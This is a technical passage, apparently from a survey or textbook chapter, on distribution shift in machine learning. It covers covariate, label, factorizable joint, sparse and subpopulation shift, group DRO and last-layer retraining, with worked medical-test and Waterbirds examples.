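The new measure gives a definite value, but that value depends partly on a convention. In Zhao and colleagues' example, before the alignment, every target point lies to the right of every source point, so every pairing has the same average distance, 2. Pairing the points in order gives a concept shift of 1, and pairing them in reverse order gives 0. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of random pairing, which gives 1/2, even though a single rule labels every point in both domains correctly. A positive value therefore doesn't show that any input's label has changed.

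Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the thermal stability of enzymes, with 9,000 samples from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a target. The estimated bound was usually slightly above the actual error and rose and fell with it. Thousands of contestants had failed to find a method that worked, which Chen and Xia blame on a large concept shift between families. The bound also followed the test error on coloured handwritten digits. It was much looser on a harder task with photographs and drawings of objects, but still showed the same trend.

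Estimating S_Y|X requires labelled target data, which a developer could use to measure the target error directly, so the method is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. It can also count noise as shift, because it compares individual labels instead of probabilities. At the input with the hidden factor, the true concept shift is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. But a random source label and a random target label differ 51.5% of the time, so the estimate would be about 0.515. With no shift, it would still be 0.495. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the input fully determines the label, and they give an upper limit for it otherwise. Some of the concept shift they found between enzyme families could be noise of this kind.

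### Worst-case training and added variables

*Worst-case training*, or distributionally robust optimization, needs no target data. It minimizes the highest loss over a set of distributions that the developer considers possible. At the input with the hidden factor, P(Y=1|x) must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the factor's share. With squared-error loss, predicting 0.5 minimizes the worst-case loss and gives an expected loss of 0.25 at any share. In the target, the old prediction of 0.55 has an expected loss of 0.27, and the correct prediction of 0.35 has one of 0.23. Worst-case training improves only slightly on the old prediction because 0.5 favors neither label. The calculation also uses the range from 0.3 to 0.8, which a learner who can't see the factor wouldn't know.

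*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier work in which worst-case methods were ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a version that minimizes the loss on the worst environment got the direction of the relation wrong, as did plain training.

Recording the missing variable addresses the cause of the shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, note that collecting more features is often cheaper than collecting enough target data for a new model, and makes the model more accurate overall. The new feature can be a proxy for the missing variable. Reddy and colleagues found that summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, were enough to recover the right direction, and that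 a covariate carrying information about the hidden variable improved predictions further. But each added variable can reduce the overlap between source and target.

### What a few target labels buy

Labels from the target are the most direct remedy. With 32 labelled target cases at the input in the example, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.08, which is small enough to suggest that 0.55 is out of date. But a small sample is enough only when the change is simple. If P(Y|X) has changed differently at every input, the learner needs labels everywhere.

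*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses one such case, in which a hidden variable shifts the inputs along only a few directions. Unlabelled target inputs reveal these directions, so labelled ones are needed only to adjust the model along them.

A learner can also train on source and target labels together. Ben-David and colleagues minimize α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. The best α rises with the number of target labels and with the total divergence A, which is roughly D + λ. Once the number of target labels reaches about d/A², where d measures the complexity of the model class, their bound is lowest at α = 1, which ignores the source data however much there is. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and the divergence they estimated between kinds of product review, the threshold is about 3,130 labels, though this is only a rough guide because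 it comes from the bound. In their experiments, the α that minimized an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error. They left out λ when they estimated A, which is the only reason A appears to be computable without target labels.

Zeng and colleagues measured the value of much smaller samples, using US census data in which most of the loss between states comes from concept shift. They predicted income, whether people had moved house, and whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. Each task had 2,550 pairs of source and target states (including Puerto Rico), with 20,000 labelled source records per pair. They wrote each record as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Then they fine-tuned the network on 32 labelled records from the target state.

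For health insurance, fine-tuning raised the macro F1 score, which weights both classes equally, by 1.2 percentage points on average. On the 500 pairs with the most severe concept shift, it raised the score by 5.4 points, which put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Fine-tuning also clearly improved predictions of who had moved, but improved income predictions only a little. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy raised the health insurance score by another 1.4 points on average but made the predictions about moving worse.

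Besides the 32 target labels for fine-tuning, Zeng and colleagues used another 32 to choose the settings for every method, including those without fine-tuning. They balanced this second set between the two classes, which usually means labelling more than 32 people to find enough of the rarer class. They also compared ways to use 64 labels. For health insurance and moving, using half for fine-tuning worked better than using all 64 to choose settings, but for income it made almost no difference.

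## Covariate and label shift together

A learner without target labels has to decide which kind of shift to assume, and the choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose 20% of source patients are ill, and a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 source patients, 180 are ill and test positive, 20 are ill and test negative, 80 are healthy and test positive, and 720 are healthy and test negative, so 26% test positive. In the target, 50% test positive, and the learner has to estimate how many patients are ill.

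Under covariate shift, a test result means the same as before. In the source, 69.2% of patients with a positive test and 2.7% of those with a negative one were ill, so the share of ill patients in the target is

0.5 × 69.2% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 36%

Under label shift, the test's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same instead, and correcting the count gives

(0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 50%

Both assumptions fit the data perfectly, and testing more patients would only give a more precise estimate of the 50% positive rate. The two answers also differ for individuals. A patient who tests positive has a 69% chance of being ill under covariate shift and a 90% chance under label shift.

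Knowledge about the test can help decide between covariate and label shift. For covariate shift to hold here, the hit rate would have to rise from 90% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 24%. If the test is a chemical reaction, these rates are unlikely to change just because the disease has spread, but they could easily change if the clinic has started giving priority to people who already have a positive result.

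### Factorizable joint shift

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that because data alone can't separate the two kinds, an assumption that covers both looks very appealing. He, Yang and Wang proposed one in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022). It requires the density ratio to be a function of the input times a function of the label:

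Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = u(x) v(y)

The shift is covariate shift if v is constant and label shift if u is constant. In general, the ratio reweights patients once for their test result and once for their health.

Let r be v(ill) / v(healthy), the relative reweighting of ill to healthy patients. For every test result, the odds of illness in the target are r times the odds in the source. The source odds for a positive test are 180 to 80, or 2.25, so if r = 2, the target odds are 4.5, a probability of 82%. We can choose u so that 50% of patients test positive, whatever r is.

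| r | Ill, given a positive test | Ill, given a negative test | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 69% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 82% | 5% | 44% |
| 4 (label shift) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 31% | 64% |

As r goes from zero to infinity, the share of ill patients goes from 0 to 100%, so the data don't narrow down that share at all. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proves this for any two-class problem in which the inputs carry some information about the label but never fully determine it. For every target input distribution and every disease rate strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one factorizable joint shift produces both.

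He et al. recognized that unlabelled target data contain too little information to find the two factors. According to Tasche, the unsupervised version of their method tended to settle on covariate shift, so they divided the input space into cells to prevent this. In the example, every r matches the observed inputs equally well, so the method's design must determine which one it selects.

The assumption still rules out some shifts. In the source, the odds of illness are 81 times higher after a positive test than after a negative one, and multiplying both odds by r preserves that ratio. Switching to a worse test, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, would reduce the ratio to 16, so it is not a factorizable joint shift. Tasche shows that, with two classes, a factorizable joint shift that leaves both P(X) and P(Y) unchanged must also leave their joint distribution unchanged.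 This rules out swapping the labels of cats and dogs when there are equally many of each.

Multiplying all the odds by the same number also preserves the ranking of patients by risk. A clinic with 100 free beds could therefore pick the 100 patients at highest risk without knowing r, although it couldn't say how many of them were ill.

One additional fact is enough to determine r. If a health agency reports that 44% of the target population is ill, then r = 2. Tasche suggests this approach for fields such as credit risk, where a central bank or statistics office may publish the overall rate. A few target labels would also be enough. Among 100 target patients with positive tests, we would expect about 69 to be ill if r = 1 and about 90 if r = 4, with a standard error under 5 percentage points.

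With more than two classes, each class after the first has its own unknown ratio. Tasche left open whether known class frequencies always determine these ratios. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* proposes adjusting u to match the target inputs, then v to match the class frequencies, and repeating, but doesn't prove that this converges. For a finite table, survey statisticians call this procedure raking, and it converges if no cell is empty.

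### One shift after the other

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* also gives a more intuitive description, which it credits to Dong, Jiang and Yang. Every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The case r = 2 works as follows:

1. The disease spreads. Each ill patient now counts twice, which raises the share of ill patients from 20% to 33% and the share of positive tests from 26% to 37%.
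2. The clinic gives priority to people with positive tests, which raises their share from 37% to 50%. The meaning of a test result doesn't change in this step, but the share of ill patients rises to 44%.

The two steps can also come in the opposite order, and any longer chain of covariate and label shifts is still a factorizable joint shift, because the density ratios multiply. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't make r easier to find. The clinic sees only the total rise from 26% to 50%, not how much of it came from each step.

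The choice of assumption matters less when the inputs nearly determine the label. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, assuming covariate shift gives a 48% share of ill patients, and assuming label shift gives 50%. If the test were perfect, both would give 50%, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity by r doesn't change them.

In this degenerate case, where the input determines the label, every label shift is also a covariate shift. The reverse need not hold, since the mix of inputs within a class can change even though each input still determines its label. When both assumptions hold, D2L recommends methods based on label shift because they need far fewer weights.

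### Why mixtures are common

Selection often depends on both the input and the label. Tasche proves that selecting people from a population produces covariate shift exactly when, among people with the same inputs, selection is independent of the label. Suppose a hospital admits people with positive tests four times as often as others and, among people with the same test result, admits the ill twice as often as the healthy because the ill feel worse. Favoring the ill rules out covariate shift, and favoring positive tests rules out label shift. Together, the two preferences produce a factorizable joint shift with r = 2.

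Selection on both variables doesn't always factorize. Suppose the hospital admits everyone who tests positive, and half of the ill and a tenth of the healthy among those who test negative. The ill are then five times as likely as the healthy to be admitted if they test negative, but equally likely if they test positive, so no single r describes the selection. Tasche offers a partial check when the population's class frequencies are known. If the fitted model implies that some people had more than a 100% chance of selection, the factorization assumption is wrong.

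D2L describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from sick patients but struggled to get samples from healthy men, so it asked students on a university campus to donate. The two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to the disease. D2L calls this extreme covariate shift, but P(Y|X) also differs if nearly every older man in the training data was sick and many older men in the real population are healthy. Reweighting can't fix this, because the training data contain almost no healthy older men.

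A change of site can alter several things at once. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out that hospitals differ in their patients' ages, in how common and severe diseases are, and in equipment and admission practices. A model trained in a hospital may do badly in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of their disease. One site may measure body mass index while another asks patients for their height and weight. Definitions also change. COVID-19 had no specific diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

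Butler and colleagues use an invented example to show the danger of misdiagnosing a shift. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different, and importance weighting barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the monitors.

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in both factors as rare and impossible to solve. Later authors consider them common. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) write in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that inputs and labels often change together in real data, and Butler and colleagues call joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare". These are judgements rather than measurements, but they are plausible because two hospitals can differ in many ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues were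 more accurate about the difficulty, since an arbitrary joint shift still can't be identified without target labels. Later work has made progress by assuming that only certain joint shifts can occur.

### Sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues assume that only the label and a few features shift. Given those, the distribution of all the other features stays fixed. In their example, a company trains a model to predict which customers will leave. Two years later, the label and the customer's state have shifted together, with departures rising in some states and falling in others. Within each state, the customers who leave look the same as before, and so do those who stay.

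Tasche's example is a medical test whose error rates change overall but stay fixed within each group defined by age and gender. Suppose the source figures above are averages over two age groups, with 80% of patients under 60. In both groups, 20% of patients have the disease and the test catches 90% of them, but it flags 5% of healthy people under 60 and 30% of healthy people over 60. The average false-alarm rate is 10%, as before.

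In the target, 80% of patients are over 60. The test is positive for 22% of the younger patients and 57% of the older ones, which is 50% overall. The clinic can now correct the count within each group:

- Under 60: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%
- Over 60: (0.57 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 45%

Weighting by group size gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 45% = 40%. Assuming plain label shift would still give 50%, because that leaves out the change in the false-alarm rate as the patients get older. Assuming covariate shift, with both age and test result as inputs, would give only 25%.

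If the clinic knows that age is the shifted feature, the only other condition is that the test separates ill from healthy people within each age group. With more than two classes, the class distributions of the remaining features must be linearly independent within each group.

Chen and colleagues also cover the harder case where the learner knows only that at most m features shifted, not which ones, and so has to rule out explanations in which other features shifted. Their theorem guarantees a unique answer if, after we fix both the features that really shifted and those in any rival set, the class distributions of the remaining features are linearly independent. With only age and one test, a rival explanation could be that the test shifted. No features would then remain to distinguish the explanations, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A second test would restore it if that test still distinguished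 ill from healthy people of the same age with the same first result. In general, m has to be less than half the number of features.

Their algorithm, SEES, looks for weights that depend on the label and at most a few features and that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. It then uses these weights to estimate the model's performance on the target and reports the selected features as an explanation of the change. On real datasets with natural shifts, its performance estimates had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods.

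Label shift is the special case of sparse joint shift in which no features shift. Covariate shift is included only if it is also sparse, meaning that the distribution of everything else stays fixed given a few features. Tasche considers sparse joint shift a suitable basis for estimating class frequencies. However, Tasche regards how to find the shifted features when theory doesn't suggest them as an open problem, and has doubts about the search methods that Chen and colleagues propose.

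### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues proposed another assumption, *generalized label shift*, in 2020. It requires label shift to hold for some representation T(X) of the inputs, but not necessarily for the raw inputs. A representation that discards all information about X satisfies this trivially, so recovering Q(Y|X) also requires T(X) to be sufficient for predicting the label in both source and target.

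Suppose positive test strips are light or dark, and the shade depends only on the batch of strips. Half the positive strips are dark in the source and 90% are dark in the target. The distribution of strips among ill patients has changed, so the label shift assumption fails. If T(X) records only whether the strip is positive, the assumption holds for T(X), and the clinic gets 50% as before.

A clinic that overlooked this could conclude that every patient is ill. If its classifier counted only dark strips as a sign of illness, the source hit rate would be 45% and the false-alarm rate 5%. In the target, 45% of strips are dark, so the corrected estimate of the share of patients who are ill would be (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.45 − 0.05) = 100%.

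Tasche proves that generalized label shift with a sufficient representation is a factorizable joint shift in which v(y) equals the true class ratio Q(y) / P(y). This removes the freedom in r. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, it also means the learner may not need to find the representation, because the EM algorithm for label shift should find the right class frequencies from the original inputs. It does so in the example, where the source probability of illness is the same for light and dark positive strips, so the shade doesn't affect the algorithm's estimate.

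No mix of ill and healthy source patients could produce so many dark strips, so label shift alone can't reproduce the target inputs exactly. A further covariate shift accounts for the difference. Adding it doesn't change the predictions for patients, but it does change the estimated distribution of strips among ill patients.

### General conditional shift

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, start from the observation that the symptoms of patients with a known disease can change, as they did after the arrival of COVID-19. They allow P(X|Y) to change, but by the same factor for every class:

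Q(x | y) / P(x | y) = h(x) for every y

For example, if a combination of symptoms becomes twice as common among people with one disease, it must also become twice as common among people with every other disease and among healthy people. Lang and Liu prove that the target distribution and h are identifiable if the source class distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target.

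They present the assumption as new, but it is equivalent to fixing v(y) at Q(y) / P(y) in a factorizable joint shift. Tasche had already studied it under the name "invariant density ratio", since the relative likelihood of any two classes at a given x stays the same. Their method trains a neural network on the source data and then applies the maximum-likelihood correction for label shift, without having to estimate h. Assuming general conditional shift therefore leads to the same answer as assuming label shift, but that answer is right in more cases.

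How far it extends that range depends on the inputs. Probabilities within each class must still add up to 1, so h has to average 1 over the source inputs of every class. For the plain positive-or-negative test, this means

0.9 h(positive) + 0.1 h(negative) = 1

0.1 h(positive) + 0.9 h(negative) = 1

and the only solution is h = 1 for both results, which is ordinary label shift. With light and dark strips there is more room. The factors 1.8 for dark strips, 0.2 for light ones and 1 for negative ones satisfy both equations. In general, h can differ from 1 only if the inputs take more distinct values than there are classes. Even then, the assumption doesn't allow a symptom to become more common among the ill alone, which is what a new variant of a disease might cause.

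## Subpopulation shift

Many shifts happen because the mix of people in a population changes, while each kind of person stays the same. In a subpopulation shift, the proportions of groups change but the distribution within each group doesn't. If P_g is the joint distribution of inputs and labels in group g, then

P(x, y) = α₁P₁(x, y) + … + α_mP_m(x, y)

Q(x, y) = β₁P₁(x, y) + … + β_mP_m(x, y)

where the α's are the groups' shares of the source and the β's are their shares of the target.

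When only the group proportions change, a model's accuracy within each group stays the same, and its overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time in a group that makes up 95% of the source, and 60% of the time in the other 5%. Its source accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. If the two groups are equally common in the target, accuracy falls to 79%.

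The drop of 17.1 points is the change in the small group's share (45 points) times the gap in accuracy (38 points). *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a general version, in which the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much risk differs between groups, and whether the shift is toward the riskier groups. If a model had the same accuracy in every group, a change in shares would not reduce its overall accuracy.

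### Relation to the other kinds of shift

If the groups are the classes, subpopulation shift is label shift. If the input determines the group, it is covariate shift. For example, if age is among the inputs, the right prediction for a 70-year-old depends only on the older group, however large that group is. If the input doesn't determine the group, subpopulation shift is generally concept shift, like the earlier case with the hidden factor.

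Groups can also combine the label with another attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images form four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
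| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly but gets every image in the two small groups wrong. If all four groups were equally common, its accuracy would be 50%.

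The whole image shows both the bird and the background, so a change in group proportions is a covariate shift with respect to the whole image. For a model that uses only the background, it is a concept shift, because 85% of training images with a water background show a waterbird, but only 50% do when the groups are equal in size.

Using the background makes sense for a model that will only be used on the source distribution. If a bird is so blurry that its shape gives even odds of a waterbird or a landbird, a water background raises the odds of a waterbird to 19 to 1, because 95% of waterbirds in the training data have a water background but only 5% of landbirds do. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained by plain empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but a *worst-group accuracy* (accuracy in the group where it did worst) of only 60%.

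### Four types

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four basic types of subpopulation shift according to what is uneven in the training data.

| Type | In the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label | Waterbirds are mostly on water, landbirds mostly on land |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare for every label | Both kinds of bird are mostly on land |
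| Class imbalance | A label is rare | Few of the birds are waterbirds |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute found in the target is missing | No bird is on snow |

Real datasets often mix these types. Waterbirds has the first three, since only 23% of its birds are waterbirds and 74% of its backgrounds are land. Attribute generalization is the hardest type because it breaks the overlap condition, while the other three give the learner at least a few examples of every group.

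### Reweighting and resampling

If the new shares are known, the correct weight for an example from group g is β_g / α_g. Developers rarely know them, so they usually aim for equal groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance classes, which work equally well for groups:

- *Subsetting* cuts every group down to the size of the smallest.
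- *Upsampling* draws examples from each group equally often.
- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on examples from rare groups.

Subsetting Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards 95% of the data. Upweighting keeps every image but gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of each landbird on land. By the effective sample size formula, the weighted dataset is equivalent to about 650 images from a balanced population.

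All three methods need a group label for every training example. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing the data by subsampling or reweighting matched the best specialised methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

A training mix can work well even if its groups are unequal in size. If 80% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds are on land, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so with enough data the best classifier ignores it, as it would with equal groups. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model with normally distributed features and a linear classifier to compute accuracy on balanced test data for 117,649 training mixes. Equal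 groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes gave about 91.8% or more. Their method uses the slope of this accuracy to decide which group to collect next, which can be cheaper than collecting rare cases until every group is the same size.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Fixed weights favor small groups, but a small group may be easy and a large one hard. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) targets the group with the highest loss instead. It looks for the model f that achieves

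min over f of max over g of R(f, P_g)

The risk under any mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group risk therefore has a low risk under every set of proportions, and the learner doesn't need to know the β's.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. It repeats these steps:

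1. Pick a group g, draw a training example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, with a step proportional to q_g.

For instance, suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and η is 0.1. A loss of 2 on a waterbird on land multiplies that group's weight by 1.22, which makes it 0.29 after rescaling. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight until the model improves on them.

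For convex losses, training with some fixed set of group weights would give the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks.

Group DRO at first did little for large networks because they can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. (Weighting examples loses its effect in long-trained networks for a similar reason.) The networks still generalize badly to new examples from rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs strong regularization, either a much larger L2 penalty than usual or early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect.

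They tested this on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, a network has to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. Each entry gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM, then for group DRO:

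| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | Did not help |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

Regularization made ERM worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. A network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong, and getting a small group wrong adds the least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 36% of the worst group's *training* images correctly on Waterbirds, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly.

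Small groups also tend to have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, gives these groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that most of an ERM network may not need different training, whereas group DRO assumes that the whole network does. They trained an ERM network on their own version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they tested it on images of the birds on a plain grey background. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction, gave too much weight to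 the background.

Deep feature reweighting first trains a network on all the data by ERM. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one, which amounts to logistic regression, on a small set with groups of equal size. Only this small set needs group labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared several methods on Waterbirds, including Just Train Twice. This method trains one network, treats the examples that network misclassifies as likely members of rare groups, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network. The average accuracies below weight each group by its share of the training data.

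| Method | Group labels it needs | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Subsetting | Training and validation data | 89.1% | Not reported |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for tuning and retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% |

None of these methods needs to know the group of a new case when it makes a prediction.

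Some later papers reported that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of each dataset separately and found that retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced. Some methods described as needing no group labels balance the held-out data indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network gets wrong.

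Retraining the last layer also can't add features that the network never learned, or guarantee that the network stops using the wrong ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and found that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

### A benchmark of 20 methods

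Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. Their main results cover the hardest case, where neither the training nor the validation data has group labels, so methods designed to use groups have to use classes instead.

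Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Several methods did worse than ERM. The researchers then balanced either the last layer's training or the training of the features below it, and measured the change from ERM in percentage points:

| Type of shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
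| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing did not help at all with attributes missing from the training data, as the overlap condition would suggest.

The gain for spurious correlations may partly come from fixing class imbalance, since Waterbirds and CelebA have both problems. MultiNLI has a spurious correlation but balanced classes, and no method beat ERM by more than half a point on it.

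Developers also have to decide which trained model to keep. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules with the ideal choice, which requires knowing the groups in the test data. Picking the model with the highest overall validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy that averaged 15 points below the ideal choice. The gap was only 1.8 points when they picked the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class*, which requires no group labels. This is probably the most useful result for developers who don't know their groups.

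They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong. A model that flags more people can find more of the sick patients in a rare group, but it may also raise more false alarms.

### Large pretrained models

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of captioned images and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of them, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, and 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The correlation was only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spuriously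 correlated with the type of car.

The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Data quality seemed to matter too. Models trained on a curated dataset of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models also differed in other ways, so curation may not explain the whole gap.

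Waterbirds is still difficult for pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested two widely used models, CLIP and SigLIP 2. Without any training on the task, both classified about 51% of the worst group correctly. Fitting a last layer to the usual unbalanced data raised this to 62% for CLIP and 67% for SigLIP 2, and retraining that layer on group-balanced data raised it to 91% and 92%.

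They then removed both small groups from the training data, so that every bird matched its background. An ordinary last layer now classified less than 25% of the worst group correctly, and they could not balance the groups because two of them had no training examples. They instead pasted cut-out birds onto many random backgrounds and trained the network to represent each bird the same way on all of them. This brought worst-group accuracy to about 92% for both models. It works because they knew that the background was irrelevant and could create the missing groups artificially. It would not work for an attribute that can't be separated from the object, such as gender in CelebA.

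Developers don't always know which attributes to worry about. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models. It captions images and uses a language model to propose spurious features, so it needs no labelled groups.

### The cost to average accuracy

One objection to training for the worst group is that it can make a model worse for most people. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%.

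The usual reply is that this average uses the training proportions, which may change. Suppose the model with accuracies of 98% and 60% is compared with a robust model that gets 94% and 90%. At the training proportions, the robust model has the lower average accuracy, 93.8% against 96.1%. Its average is higher once the small group's share passes about 12%, and with equal groups it is 92% against 79%.

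*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports the same pattern. Without a shift, ERM had 78.5% accuracy and a distributionally robust method had 77.5%. The robust method was slightly more accurate at the smallest shift tested, and at the largest it had 69.9% accuracy to ERM's 67.1%.

The reply is weaker if the proportions are unlikely to change much, or if the developer can estimate the new ones and weight for them. It also fails if the labels in the worst group can't be predicted. If they are random, like coin tosses, every model gets about half of them wrong, and the worst-group objective is about the same for a model that is perfect on the other groups as for one that is wrong on 40% of their examples. But where low accuracy in one group is unacceptable in itself, as it may be in medicine, the case for worst-group training doesn't depend on a shift.

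All these methods also assume that the makeup of each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods.

### Hidden groups and proxies

If nobody has recorded the groups and the inputs don't reveal them, correcting for covariate shift or label shift will generally give the wrong answer. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, show what a learner needs instead. If U is the hidden group, then

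Q(y | x) is proportional to Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x) × Q(u) / P(u)

This is the label shift correction with groups in place of classes. In the hidden-factor example, half the people with a certain input had the factor, and it raised P(Y=1) from 0.3 to 0.8. If the factor's share of the whole population falls from 50% to 10%, the ratio Q(u) / P(u) is 0.2 for people with the factor and 1.8 for people without it. The new P(Y=1) for that input is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.35, as before.

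If the source data include U, the learner can estimate every term on the right-hand side. It trains a classifier to predict the group and uses black box shift estimation to estimate the new group frequencies from unlabelled target inputs. This is useful when, for example, a hospital collected sensitive information for a study but doesn't have it for new patients.

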